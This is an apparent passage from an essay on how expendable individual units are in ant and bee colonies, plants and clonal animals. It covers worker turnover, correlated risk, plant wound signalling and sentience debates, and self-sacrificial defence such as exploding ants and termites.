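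The broadest evidence on how much ant colonies invest in each worker comes from cuticle, the hard outer covering that protects an ant and takes a lot of nitrogen to build. *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025) used X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species to measure how much of the body was cuticle. In workers, the share ranged from 6.6% to 35%. Among 325 species, those with larger colonies had less cuticle for their body size, after the analysis accounted for diet, climate and shared ancestry. Matte and colleagues suggest that workers with little cuticle are individually more expendable because the colony can produce them quickly.

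Thin cuticle could allow a colony to grow large, or workers in a large colony could need less armour because the colony defends them collectively. Models in which cuticle influenced colony size fitted the data slightly better than models with the opposite direction, but the difference was too small to decide between them. The study supports a low $c$ in large colonies, but it measured cuticle and colony size, not how many offspring a colony loses when a worker dies.

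### How fast foragers die and when replacement fails

Kwapich and Tschinkel (2015), in *Limited flexibility and unusual longevity shape forager allocation*, measured deaths among Florida harvester ants. They caught foragers at wild nests, sprayed them with fluorescent ink and later counted how many marked ants were still alive. An average colony had 328 foragers and lost 3.7% of them a day, or about 12 ants, so the whole foraging force turned over in about 27 days. From May to August, colonies replaced more than 90% of the foragers they lost.

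Other ants have heavier losses. Kwapich and Tschinkel cite earlier work on the desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor*, whose colonies lose 16.4% of their foragers a day but keep the number of foragers stable for most of the active season. Fire ant colonies can grow while replacing up to half their adults in a month.

Harvester ant foragers have high turnover even though they are not worn out. Kwapich and Tschinkel enclosed some nests in low-walled pens that cut the foraging area by about 99%. After 20 days, 55% of the foragers in the pens were alive, compared with 27% at the other nests. In the laboratory, about a tenth of well-fed foragers were still alive 180 days after capture. The pens lengthened a forager's remaining life by 57%, which would allow at least 154 more trips if she made ten a day. The colony therefore loses a good deal of possible work each time a forager dies in the wild. Old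 honeybee foragers are closer to the spent workers described by the theory, because honeybees deteriorate within about two and a half weeks of starting to forage, and protection from outside dangers does not by itself lengthen their lives.

Harvester ant colonies can do little to replace foragers faster. When more than 80% of the original foragers died within 20 days, about 4% a day, half the colonies ended up with 20–40% fewer foragers. The ordinary death rate is only slightly lower, at 3.7%. In an earlier experiment that Kwapich and Tschinkel describe, researchers removed half of a colony's foragers. A week later, no new foragers had appeared and larvae had died in proportion to the number of foragers removed, although the nest still held other adults and thousands of stored seeds. In the 2015 study, most colonies took about a month to recover from the same loss.

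These results are evidence against the premise that losing workers does a lineage little harm, at least when a harvester ant colony loses many at once. The largest term in the formula appears to be $g$, the work missed before successors are ready. The results also suggest that Clark and Dukas's lifetime-delivery rule fits this ant better than a rule that assumes workers can be replaced quickly and with few resources.

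Honeybees respond more quickly. When foragers disappear, younger bees can start leaving their jobs in the hive to forage within 24 hours. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues report that colonies from which researchers removed workers in spring had caught up with untouched colonies by the end of the season, in both worker numbers and stores of honey or pollen. This supports the premise, although counting offspring colonies and males would measure the lineage's loss more directly. However, workers in reduced colonies start foraging younger and live shorter lives.

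How much a colony loses when a worker dies also depends on how many workers it has. In many species, larger colonies produce more new queens and males, but only up to a certain size. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues list one ant species in which queens with more workers had more eggs, but only up to 20 workers. All else equal, a colony of that species would have fewer eggs after losing one of 10 workers, but not after losing one of 21. They describe the evidence linking a colony's condition to its reproductive success as rather scanty.

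Even the honeybee's flexible system can fail. *A Quantitative Model of Honey Bee Colony Population Dynamics* (Khoury, Myerscough and Barron, 2011) divides a colony into hive bees and foragers. In the model, the colony settles at a stable size if the forager death rate is below a critical level. If the death rate stays above that level, the colony shrinks rapidly and eventually fails. The switch to earlier foraging then does harm, because it exposes young bees to danger and leaves fewer in the hive to raise the next generation. *A deeper understanding of system interactions can explain contradictory field results* adds early deaths among young hive bees to the model and finds that the colony then fails at a lower forager death rate.

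These thresholds come from a model, but field data on harvester ants show a similar change. A colony absorbs deaths up to some rate and shrinks above it. What a colony needs to replace one worker is therefore a poor guide to what it loses when many die. If a colony loses 10 units from one death, it may lose far more than 5,000 from 500 deaths in the same week, because the dead include the workers who would have fed the replacements.

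### Independent and shared losses

Suppose each of a colony's 1,000 workers has an independent 1% chance of dying today. About ten will die, almost always between 1 and 20. If there is instead a 1% chance that a flood will kill all 1,000 at once, the average number of deaths and each worker's risk are the same, but the colony's prospects are much worse. If the danger returns every day for 100 days, the first colony has to replace about 1% of its workers a day, which even a harvester ant colony can manage, while the second has only a 37% chance of surviving.

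A small risk to the whole colony on a single day can be a greater expected loss than the deaths of several workers. If replacing a worker sets the colony back 10 units, ten separate deaths set it back about 100. If the colony can still expect to produce offspring worth 50,000 units, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 500. A worker's death is a small loss only while enough of the colony remains to rear a replacement.

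Shared risks also affect lineages over many generations. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, explains this with two types of animal. One always leaves 5 offspring, and the other leaves either 9 or 1 with equal chance. Both have an arithmetic mean of 5. But each generation multiplies the number left by the one before, so when all members of a type share good and bad years, the right average is the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ outcomes. For 9 and 1 it is $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$.

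If a separate coin toss decides the fate of each risky animal, about half leave 9 offspring and half leave 1. In a large population, the risky type then multiplies by about 5 every generation, as the safe type does. If one toss decides for all of them, the risky type multiplies by 9 in some generations and by 1 in others. After five good generations and five bad ones, each original risky animal has $9^5$, or 59,049, descendants, while each original safe animal has $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, about 165 times as many.

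Okasha also gives two approximate formulas from the biologist John Gillespie for how much this variability reduces a type's success. The reduction is the variance in offspring number divided by the population size when the risks are independent, or divided by 2 when everyone shares the risk. In a population of 1,000, a shared risk therefore reduces success 500 times as much as an independent risk with the same variance. In a population of ten, the reduction is only five times as large, because individual luck averages out less in a small group.

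Most dangers are partly shared. A predator may take one ant at a time, but predators may also be more common in some years than in others. The economist Arthur Robson and the biologist John McNamara dealt with such mixtures in the 1990s. Their measure of a type's long-run success is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\log r(s)$$

where $s$ is a kind of year, $p(s)$ is how often it occurs, and $r(s)$ is the average number of offspring per member of the type in such a year. Independent risks affect only the average within a year. Shared risks make $r(s)$ itself vary from year to year, and the logarithm penalises that variation.

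In a hypothetical example, the colonies of a cautious type of ant increase in number by 5% a year. A bold type forages in richer, more dangerous places, and its colonies would increase by 20% a year if none died. If each bold colony has an independent 8% chance of dying in any year, the bold type multiplies by $1.2 \times 0.92 = 1.104$ a year and outgrows the cautious one. If instead no bold colonies die in nine years out of ten and a drought kills 80% of them in the tenth, an average of 8% still die each year. But the geometric mean of the bold type's yearly growth factor is then only about 1.022, so the cautious type outgrows it. After 50 years, the cautious type has grown about 11-fold. The bold type has grown about 141-fold with independent deaths and about threefold with five droughts.

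Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, proved the general result. If the environment never changes, natural selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. If the environment varies at random, selection favours a type that is strictly less averse to independent risks than to risks that all individuals share. It may even favour a gamble that is worse for each individual. If the independent risk in the ant example rises from 8% to 10%, every bold colony is more likely to die than it was under the drought, yet the type multiplies by 1.08 a year, compared with 1.022 under the drought.

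A later paper, *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, narrows the result by separating shared risks into gradual changes in birth and death rates and disasters that suddenly shrink a population. In its model, the gradual changes enter as an ordinary expected utility, in which only an individual's own odds matter. This suggests the extra aversion to shared risk applies mainly to disasters.

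Robson's result concerns risks shared by every member of a type, which may differ from risks shared by every member of a colony. A flood that drowns all 1,000 workers in a colony is a shared loss for that colony, but it may be one independent loss among many for a lineage with a thousand colonies in different valleys. A clone growing on a single hillside has no such protection from fire. Scattering its members over many fields would protect it better from fire than from disease, because clone-mates have nearly the same genes, so an infection that can kill one can often kill the others.

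A lineage can also protect itself by not exposing all its members to the same danger. Okasha notes that if every strategy leaves no offspring in some kind of year, a type that always uses the same one will eventually die out, while a type whose members use a mixture can survive. Ant colonies divide their risks differently, by sending some workers outside while the queen and the younger workers stay in the nest. According to AntWiki, when enemies are too strong, a colony may close its entrance and live on food stored in the young workers' bodies. Foragers caught outside may die, but the queen and enough workers to raise their replacements remain.

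## Damage responses in plants

A plant can usually replace the leaves a caterpillar eats, much as an ant colony can replace lost foragers. Plants have no nerves, yet an injured plant sends signals to its undamaged leaves, changes its chemistry and sometimes sheds the injured part. Most botanists think plants do this without feeling anything.

### From the wound to distant leaves

Much of the evidence comes from *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that many laboratories grow. When a caterpillar bites a leaf, damaged cells release glutamate, a common amino acid. Plantae's *Glutamate is a wound-induced signal that activates long-distance calcium signaling* summarises the 2018 experiments in which Masatsugu Toyota and colleagues identified this signal. Glutamate binds to receptor proteins, and calcium levels inside the cells then rise. This rise spreads in a wave through the phloem, which carries sugar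 around the plant, and through fine channels between cells.

The calcium signal reaches distant leaves within minutes, according to the University of Missouri's *Plants capable of rapid, long-distance defensive signaling to warn leaves of danger*. There, the calcium leads the plant to produce defence hormones such as jasmonate, which alter its growth and make its tissues harder for insects to live on.

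*The glutamate receptor-like 3.3 and 3.6 mediate systemic resistance to insect herbivores* found, in experiments with mutant plants, that two of the receptors help protect undamaged leaves from aphids and caterpillars. In an earlier experiment it cites, caterpillars gained weight faster on plants lacking both receptors, but aphids bred no better on them.

*Nervous system-like signaling in plant defense* notes that glutamate also carries signals between nerve cells in mammals. But the plant's calcium wave seems to travel differently from a nerve impulse. *Diffusion and bulk flow of amino acids mediate calcium waves in plants* attributes the wave to amino acids that spread from the wound and cause each cell they reach to take in calcium. In plants without one of the receptors, calcium still rose beside the wound, but the wave did not travel.

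Glutamate does not fully explain the signalling either. *Glutathione triggers leaf-to-leaf, calcium-based plant defense signaling*, published in 2025, describes a mutant whose defence signalling was weaker than normal even though it accumulates a lot of glutamate. The mutant has too little glutathione, another small molecule.

### The threshold for a response

Defences take resources that a plant could use for growth, so responding to every sign of danger would be wasteful. *A comparison of plants and animals in their responses to risk* (Karban, Orrock and colleagues, 2016) applies error management theory to this problem, which predicts that natural selection favours whichever mistake does less harm, a false alarm or a missed attack.

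A simple version shows how expendability affects the answer. Let $q$ be the probability of an attack, $D$ the loss from being undefended when an attack comes, and $F$ the cost of a defence that turns out to be unnecessary. Defending is worthwhile when

$$qD > (1-q)F, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{F}{D+F}$$

If $F$ is 1 and a mouse would lose 99 in an attack, it should react whenever the probability of attack is above 1%. A seedling that would lose 9 should react above 10%, and an established shrub that would lose only 1 should react above 50%.

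Karban and colleagues report patterns that fit this reasoning. Plants generally have a higher threshold than animals for responding to a threat. Seedlings tolerate damage much less well than adult plants, and in woody plants chemical defences increase during the seedling stage and decrease later. Plants keep permanent defences in their seeds, but can increase defences in their leaves and roots after an attack begins.

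This supports part of the argument about expendable units, since organisms that lose less from an injury do seem to need more evidence of danger before they respond. But an injury that an organism survives can itself be useful evidence. A plant that loses part of a leaf gains reliable evidence that a caterpillar is present, whereas a mouse caught by an owl would probably die before it could use what it learned. A bite that does a plant almost no harm can therefore still be worth a response throughout the plant.

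Earlier signs of attack can also make a plant's later responses faster and stronger, an effect botanists call priming. It resembles sensitization in animals but involves no nerves.

### Shedding leaves and killing cells

A plant may benefit from dropping a leaf that has enough insects on it. Some aphids live inside galls, or enclosed swellings, on cottonwood leaves. Williams and Whitham (1986), in *Premature Leaf Abscission*, found that leaves with three or more galls were 20 times as likely to fall early as leaves with none, and four times as likely as leaves with one. At least 98% of the aphids in the fallen leaves died, most within 48 hours. No more than 1% escaped by moving to a safer gall. Leaf fall reduced the aphid population by 25% on one species of cottonwood and 53% on another.

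Williams and Whitham count early leaf fall as a defence only to the extent that it reduces the number of pests and does the tree more good than harm. The aphid deaths meet the first condition. The harm to the tree is harder to judge, but the fallen leaves were probably less useful to it than healthy ones. Only a week after the aphids arrived, leaves without galls contained 10.9% more chlorophyll than leaves with them, and the difference kept growing.

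Patharkar, Gassmann and Walker (2017), in *Leaf shedding as an anti-bacterial defense in Arabidopsis cauline leaves*, found good evidence that sick leaves don't fall off simply because they are sick. They infected leaves on the plant's flowering stem with bacteria and counted how many had fallen three days later. Mutants with impaired defences had more symptoms of disease than normal plants but shed fewer leaves. If sickness alone made leaves fall, the mutants should have shed more.

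The leaf's base can also react to an infection that has not reached it. When Patharkar and colleagues infected only the outer half of a leaf, cells at the base swelled and partly separated. The bacteria carried a gene that made them glow, and the researchers found no glow in the inner half. The leaf detached completely only when bacteria touched the base.

They propose that a plant contains a minor infection by limiting the bacteria's growth, and sheds the leaf when the infection gets out of control. The leaf's remaining value would explain such a threshold. If a leaf can still supply sugar worth 10 units, and an infection that spread would do 200 units of damage to the rest of the plant, shedding the leaf is worthwhile once the chance of spread exceeds 5%.

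Plants can also sacrifice individual cells. In the hypersensitive response, the cells around an infection die rapidly, which restricts the bacteria. Patharkar and colleagues tested one strain that caused this response, and the leaves collapsed within 20 hours. Plants infected with two other strains shed about as many leaves without this collapse.

### Buds held in reserve

A plant can recover from losing shoots if it has buds that can grow into new ones. Many perennials have a bud bank, a stock of dormant buds that can grow after damage or a cold season. The buds contain very little carbon compared with the organs that carry them, according to *A starting guide to root ecology*. However, woody plants with underground bud banks are typically shorter than those that regenerate from seed, because they put resources into these bud-bearing organs. Some plants can also form new buds in response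 to injury. Klimešová, Malíková and colleagues (2014) call these the potential bud bank in *Potential Bud Bank Responses to Apical Meristem Damage and Environmental Variables*.

*Plant Compensatory Responses* (Tuomi, Nilsson and Astrom, 1994) mathematically models how many seeds a plant produces after grazers remove some of its active growing points. In the model, the number depends on what proportion of the plant's buds are dormant and how readily damage activates them. In some cases the plant overcompensates, producing more seeds than it would have without the damage.

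A hypothetical plant with ten buds shows how this can happen. Each surviving shoot yields 20 seeds. In some years, grazers come once, early in the season, and eat every shoot that has started to grow. A plant that opens all ten buds at once produces 200 seeds in a year without grazers and none in a year with them. A plant that opens four and keeps six in reserve produces 80 seeds without grazers and 120 with them, because the six dormant buds grow to replace the four lost shoots.

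Damage raised this plant's output from 80 to 120, but only because the plant was holding back most of its buds. In a year without grazers, it would have produced more by opening all ten. Keeping buds in reserve gives a higher average yield than opening them all if grazers come in more than half of years.

Dormant buds might instead be a by-product of competition for light, since a plant that puts its growth into one tall stem has less left for side branches. *Overcompensation* describes how Lennartsson and colleagues tested this in two subspecies of *Gentianella*, a small wildflower. Using a field experiment and models of population growth, they found that competition alone could not maintain the plants' restrained branching. The trait persisted only with occasional damage to the stem tips. In these plants, at least, the reserve of buds seems to be partly an adaptation to losing shoots.

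### Optimal defence theory

Optimal defence theory predicts that a plant will protect each part in proportion to its value and its risk of attack. A part's value is how much reproduction the plant would lose without it. For example, a young leaf worth 10 units with a 20% risk of attack has an expected loss of 2 units, while an old leaf worth 2 units with a 50% risk has an expected loss of 1. The theory therefore predicts that the young leaf will get more protection, even though insects are less likely to attack it.

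This theory is the closest botanical counterpart to the premise that bad feelings are stronger when an injury does more harm to the organism. It concerns defensive chemicals instead of feelings, and researchers can measure those chemicals.

McCall and Fordyce (2010), in *Can optimal defense theory be used to predict the distribution*, combined published and unpublished studies of where plants keep their defensive chemicals. Concentrations were higher in young leaves than in old ones, as optimal defense theory predicts if young leaves are more valuable. The difference probably doesn't arise because leaves start with a fixed amount of the chemicals and dilute them as they expand, since it was about the same whether or not the young leaves had finished expanding.

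McCall and Fordyce found no evidence that flowers had higher concentrations of defensive chemicals than leaves, although a flower might seem more valuable because it can produce seeds. They suggest that strong defences could interfere with attracting pollinators. *Is protection against florivory consistent with the optimal defense hypothesis?* gives another possible explanation, which is that flowers may contribute less to a plant's reproduction than young leaves do. In a plant that releases cyanide when insects chew it, the capacity to release cyanide was low in flowers and highest in young leaves, matching how much each contributed to reproduction.

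These results moderately support the theory. McCall and Fordyce assumed that young leaves were more valuable. Because the theory combines value, risk and the cost of defence, it can fit almost any pattern if researchers estimate these quantities after seeing the results. Measuring value independently, as the cyanide study did, tests the theory more strictly.

### Signals between connected ramets

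White clover spreads by runners, so many of its ramets, or rooted plants, stay connected. When a caterpillar feeds on one ramet, its neighbours can increase their defences before the caterpillar reaches them. *Timing of systemic resistance induced by local exogenous ABA application* cites an experiment in which damage to older clover ramets raised the tannin content of leaves and improved the growth of connected young ramets. In a sedge, researchers applied jasmonate to old ramets, and caterpillars then did much less damage to the connected young ones.

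The clover's leaves became less palatable 38 to 51 hours after caterpillars attacked, which is slow compared with the calcium wave in *Arabidopsis*. Gómez, Van Dijk and Stuefer point out in *Timing of induced resistance in a clonal plant network* that defences in the wrong place or at the wrong time could reduce the plant's fitness. If the caterpillar leaves or dies within a day, the neighbouring ramets put resources into defences they don't need.

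The signals may also affect where a caterpillar feeds. A ramet's attractiveness to insects varies with its age. In *Systemic induced resistance*, Gómez, Onoda and colleagues tested whether a caterpillar's preferences among ramets changed once the plant had raised its defences. They suggest that clover may use this response to spread risk. A clone that loses a few leaves from each of ten ramets may recover more easily than one that loses every leaf of its youngest ramet.

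Plants can also detect chemicals that an injured neighbour releases into the air. Karban and colleagues describe sagebrush that responded more strongly to these chemicals from genetically identical plants than from genetically different ones, and more strongly to those from relatives than from unrelated plants. Damage to a close relative may be better evidence that the same insects can eat the receiving plant, so the stronger response need not be a way of helping relatives.

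### Risk and reward in pea roots

Plants can also respond to uncertain rewards. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016) describes an experiment in which Efrat Dener, Hagai Shemesh, Alex Kacelnik and colleagues grew pea plants with their roots split between two pots. Both pots had the same average concentration of nutrients, but it stayed constant in one and varied in the other. The researchers weighed the roots in each pot after three months, according to Taylor's *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*.

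The peas grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher.

Risk-sensitivity theory, which biologists developed for foraging animals, predicts this switch. If a plant needs 5 units of nutrients to produce seeds, a steady supply of 4 guarantees failure, while an even chance of 1 or 7 lets it succeed half the time. If the steady supply is 8, the plant always succeeds, and an even chance of 4 or 12 would only add a risk of failure. Schmid (2016), in *Decision-Making*, calls the peas' choice rational and says that researchers have rarely seen animals choose the option that maximises fitness in this way.

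The way roots respond to nitrogen could produce some of the peas' switch even if it did not evolve to deal with variation. For example, if roots in poor soil grew by 0, 1 or 4 units at nutrient levels of 0, 1 and 2, a pot that alternated between 0 and 2 would produce an average of 2 units of growth, while a pot that stayed at 1 would produce only 1. In rich soil, where each extra bit of nutrient adds less growth than the last, variation would reduce average growth. Kacelnik acknowledged that the researchers did not know whether the peas' physiology was specifically adapted to risk.

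Peas also respond to changes in nutrient supply. In *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010) found that pea plants put more resources into roots where nutrient levels were rising, even when their other roots were in richer soil.

The pea experiment varied food but not danger. Plants can also accept more danger to get more food. Karban and colleagues cite research on *Mimosa pudica*, whose leaves fold when touched, as evidence that plants short of light tolerate a greater risk of being eaten. Hungry animals likewise take more risks to feed. Even an organism without nerves can become bolder when it has more to gain, which is another reason not to treat boldness as a sign of weaker pain.

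### The dispute over plant sentience

Scientists already disagreed about whether plants had mental capacities when Charles and Francis Darwin compared roots to brains in an 1880 book. *Plant cognition after Darwin*, a 2026 historical paper, describes the question as still controversial. Some scientists attribute awareness, learning and possibly a kind of consciousness to plants. Many others reject this because the evidence is thin and plants have no nervous system.

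Supporters of plant sentience object to making nerves a requirement. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* argues that plants lack an obvious brain but may have something that does the same job. It proposes the meristems as the site of consciousness. It also cites experiments by J. C. Bose, who reported that phloem conducts electrical impulses at 12 to 40 centimetres per second. *The CBC theory and its entailments* defends a theory that traces consciousness to single cells. It cites as evidence learning, decision-making and good or bad sensations in plants, as well as the effects of anaesthetics on them.

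*G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings* is a 2026 paper on the nineteenth-century philosopher and physicist Gustav Fechner. It suggests that a plant might feel and act without complex memory or reasoning, because it is so sensitive to small changes around it.

*Debunking a myth* examines twelve claims for plant consciousness and rejects the idea. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026) lists some of the sceptics' replies. One is that all organisms behave in goal-directed ways, so adaptive behaviour does not prove consciousness. Another is that electrical activity works differently in plants than in animals, since in plants it depends on the movement of hydrogen and chloride ions.

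*Plant emotion revisited* takes an intermediate position, attributing emotions to plants but treating them as processes that combine information from many cells and need not be conscious. If nothing experiences these emotions, they would not count as pain.

The sceptics have the better case at present. Chemistry can explain the known responses to wounds, such as glutamate release and jasmonate production, without assuming any feeling. The evidence from anaesthetics is weak, because a drug can disrupt signalling between cells whether or not the organism is conscious. Plants also lack nerves, which every organism that scientists confidently regard as conscious has. This makes plant sentience less likely but does not rule it out.

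### Why plants are a poor test of expendability

Even if plants feel no pain, this would not show that having expendable parts removes pain. Plants also lack brains and cannot flee, and either fact could explain the absence of pain. An animal in pain can pull away, protect the wound and avoid the same danger next time. A rooted plant can do little of this, so it might gain nothing from pain even if it could not replace its leaves.

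Plant sentience would be more informative, because it would mean that an organism could have feelings even though it can lose and regrow many of its parts. That would count against the idea that expendability abolishes feeling, although expendability could still weaken it.

Clonal marine animals such as corals have nerves, which removes one of the differences. Karban and colleagues note that these animals still resemble plants in that they stay in one place, have many redundant parts, survive being partly eaten, and often respond to attack locally. But if corals turned out to feel no pain, their inability to flee could still be the reason. Comparing sterile ants with solitary wasps avoids this problem, because both can flee.

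## Defence that kills the defender

Ants, bees and termites can usually run or fly from an enemy, but some have weapons that kill the insect that uses them. Shorter and Rueppell (2012), in *A review on self-destructive defense behaviors in social insects*, distinguish these weapons from the ordinary dangers of fighting. An ant that fights a spider may be killed, but a honeybee that stings a bear loses part of her abdomen and dies even if the bear runs away.

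Shorter and Rueppell also include workers that die while closing or repairing the nest, and sick workers that leave before they can infect others. By the replacement-cost rule, a sterile worker should die in these ways if the colony gains more from her death than it loses by replacing her.

### Barbed stings

The barbs on a honeybee's sting lock into the victim's skin, and muscles at the end of her abdomen then release venom into the wound. When she pulls away, a weak connection in her abdomen breaks, leaving the sting and venom sac behind. The sac can keep delivering venom for up to a minute, and an alarm scent from the sting attracts other workers.

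A bee can live for hours or days after it stings. Shorter and Rueppell cite a 1951 report that half of the bees that had stung died within 18 hours, while some lived for more than 114 hours. Before it dies, a bee without a sting can still chase, bite and harass the attacker.

The bee's sting probably evolved to tear off as a defence against vertebrates, whose elastic skin makes it hard to pull out. A bee would gain little by leaving its sting in another insect, because a small amount of venom can kill an insect and the attackers may be as numerous as the defenders. A colony may benefit from driving off a bear even if many bees die, but it may not benefit from losing a bee to kill one wasp.

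Stings that tear off evolved separately in honeybees, harvester ants and several tropical wasps, all of them eusocial. Harvester ants are a surprising case because their colonies are slow to replace lost foragers, so each death does more harm to the colony.

### Ants and termites that burst

In some Southeast Asian ants of the genus *Colobopsis*, the smaller workers have huge glands that run from the head into the abdomen. During a fight, a worker contracts her abdomen until its wall splits and a sticky, corrosive fluid spills onto her opponent. She may first wrap herself around the other insect and place the end of her abdomen against its face. Shorter and Rueppell report that 16 of 17 species examined had the enlarged glands, but workers burst in only nine.

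Territorial combat with rival arthropods triggers the bursting, according to *Colobopsis explodens sp. n., model species for studies on “exploding ants”*. Many of these fights are one against one and far from the nest, so a single ant may die to kill a single enemy. One explanation is that the small workers take fewer resources to rear than the larger workers of competing species. If replacing a burst worker takes 1 unit of resources and replacing her victim takes 4, her colony loses 100 units in a hundred such fights and the rival colony loses 400. But her colony benefits only if it gains territory worth more than 100 units. When Shorter and Rueppell wrote their review, nobody had fully compared what a colony loses and gains from bursting, sting loss or nest sealing.

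Termites of several species burst to block tunnels. When *Globitermes sulphureus* soldiers burst, they release a fluid that hardens in air and traps attacking ants, and they can keep biting for a few minutes afterwards. *Glossotermes oculatus* soldiers burst in the nest's tunnels but try to escape or hide when disturbed outside. A sticky corpse can hold up a raid in a tunnel, but ants in the open can walk around it. These soldiers therefore seem to burst where their deaths will help the colony most, rather than whenever they are in danger.

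Some African termites have no soldiers, and their workers defend the colony by bursting. *Anenteotermes cherubimi sp. n., a tiny dehiscent termite from Central Africa* describes how a worker seizes an ant in its jaws. The worker's abdominal muscles then convulse, its back splits and coils of its gut burst out.

Workers of the termite *Neocapritermes taracua* carry a more elaborate weapon, blue crystals that build up in pouches on their backs as they age. Bourguignon, Šobotník and colleagues, in *Molecular Mechanism of the Two-Component Suicidal Weapon of Neocapritermes taracua Old Workers*, found that the crystals consist almost entirely of one enzyme. The worker's salivary glands hold mildly toxic hydroquinones. When its body ruptures in a fight, the enzyme mixes with the hydroquinones and quickly converts them into highly toxic benzoquinones. The crystals also become extremely sticky when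 they touch the termite's blood.

A termite worker stores the ingredients of its poison separately, so it can carry them without poisoning itself. IOCB Prague's *Kamikaze termites protect their colony with the help of a special enzyme* reports that the enzyme stays active on the termite's back throughout its life, so the poison works immediately in an attack.

### Ants that close the nest from outside

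Workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* risk their lives before any enemy appears. The colony closes its nest entrance at sunset, and one to eight workers stay outside to finish sealing it, as Tofilski, Couvillon and colleagues (2008) describe in *Pre-emptive defensive self-sacrifice by ant workers*. These ants help seal the entrance from the start and do not try to dig their way back in, so they are not foragers that came home late. They kick sand over the hole for up to 50 minutes, until a human observer cannot tell it from the surrounding ground.

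By morning the ants are no longer near the entrance. Wind may blow them away, and other ants may kill them. *Sacrificial ants* reports that only six of 23 ants left outside in experiments survived.

A *Forelius* colony has more than 100,000 workers, so even eight deaths a night would come to less than 3% of the colony in a year. If each death reduces the colony's future reproduction by a hundred-thousandth, eight deaths are worthwhile when hiding the entrance lowers that night's risk of losing the whole colony by more than 1 in 12,500. By the same reasoning, a colony of 1,000 would need a reduction of more than 1 in 125.

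Whether the benefit is that large depends on what the closed entrance keeps out, which is uncertain. In the University of Sussex's *Puzzle of ants' suicide mission to protect the nest* (2008), Francis Ratnieks, one of the researchers, suggested that it keeps out ants of the same species, parasites, predators or floodwater from sudden rainstorms. The colony may also lose less than a full working life when each ant dies. Discover's *Brazilian Ants Sacrifice a Few Relatives Each Day for the Greater Good* reports Tofilski's conjecture that the ants outside are old or sick.

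### Sick ants and infected pupae

Workers may also leave the nest because they are ill. *Moribund Ants Leave Their Nests to Die in Social Isolation* (Heinze and Walter, 2010) reports a study of the small ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus*. According to Shorter and Rueppell, a fungus killed 74% of the exposed workers within ten days. Of the workers that died, 70.5% had left the nest first, some of them days before death. Their nestmates did not carry them out or drive them away.

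Parasites can change an animal's behaviour for their own benefit. To test whether the fungus had made the ants leave the nest in order to spread, Heinze and Walter used carbon dioxide to make workers sick without infecting them. These workers also left, which counts strongly against manipulation by the fungus. Leaving also shortened their lives. National Geographic's *Terminally ill ants choose to die alone* reports that poisoned workers lived longer when the researchers blocked the exit.

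Honeybees behave similarly. Workers treated with carbon dioxide or a drug that stops cell division promptly tried to leave the hive, ate less and stopped feeding other bees, even when they showed no sign of illness. The evidence is weaker for bees with natural infections, because a bee that fails to return may simply have lost the ability to navigate.

An infected pupa cannot walk away, but adult ants can kill it before the infection becomes contagious. In the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, adults open the cocoon of a fatally infected pupa, bite the pupa and disinfect it. They detect the infection from waxy compounds on the pupa's surface. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* notes that these compounds evaporate so little that an ant must touch the pupa or be very close to it to detect them.

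The compounds could be a by-product of infection or a signal that evolved because it prompts adults to kill the pupa. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues, working in Sylvia Cremer's research group in Austria, tested these explanations in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies* (2025). They infected pupae with a fungus and kept them alone for three days, then left some alone and put others with two adult workers for up to 42 hours. They did the same with uninfected pupae. Adults rub their own waxes onto pupae, so the researchers first fed the adults sugar containing a heavy form of carbon so they could subtract the adults' contribution.

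Among 323 worker pupae, two of the wax compounds increased only on infected pupae that had adults with them. Immune genes became more active in infected pupae whether or not adults were present. This pattern is good evidence of a signal, because if infection or the immune response produced the waxes automatically, they should also have increased on infected pupae without adults.

Dawson and colleagues also coated healthy pupae with extracts from signalling or non-signalling pupae. Adults opened more of the cocoons that carried extract from signalling pupae. The difference was only just statistically significant for worker pupae, but it was clearer when the researchers put the same extract on queen pupae.

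Infected queen pupae did not signal, even though they had received about ten times as much fungus. One explanation, based on Hamilton's rule, is that a future queen gives up far more offspring by dying than a worker does. But the queen pupae were also recovering. Their infections peaked and then fell almost threefold, while infections in worker pupae kept growing. Dawson and colleagues suspect that a queen pupa would signal too if the infection overwhelmed her immune system. Testing this would require queen pupae that were certain to die.

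### Soldiers in clonal animals

Some aphid clones live inside galls, and predators can enter through a hole in the gall wall. When young *Nipponaphis monzeni* aphids find a hole, they repair it by discharging a body fluid that hardens into plaster. Some shrivel to a third of their original size, and others get stuck in the plaster and become part of the repair. They repair holes even when no predator is present.

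Another aphid, *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, repairs its gall without dying, mainly by making healthy plant tissue grow over the hole. This takes ten days or more. Shorter and Rueppell suggest that *Nipponaphis* can sustain the deaths caused by its own repairs because its colonies usually contain thousands of aphids.

In a third species, *Quadrartus yoshinomiyai*, the defenders are females that have finished reproducing. They gather at the outer edges of the gall and store a waxy secretion in their abdomens. When a predator attacks, a female releases the wax and glues herself to the predator, which immobilises it and leaves her unable to free herself.

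The sea anemone *Anthopleura elegantissima* has warrior polyps that can survive a fight. It spreads over Pacific shores by dividing, so a patch of rock may hold hundreds of clone-mates. Where two clones meet, the polyps along the border serve as warriors. They have larger stinging sacs than those in the middle of the clone, and smaller gonads or none. A warrior attacks by leaving pieces of stinging tissue on its opponent. It gives up reproduction and risks injury to protect the genetically identical polyps behind it.

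Soldiers of the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* always die without reproducing. The mother lays an egg inside the egg of a moth, and the wasp embryo divides into a clone that can number more than a thousand. Most of the larvae grow into adult wasps inside the moth's caterpillar. The others become soldiers, which attack rival parasites and die once their siblings have eaten the caterpillar. Because a soldier will die there whether or not it fights, it has little to lose by fighting.

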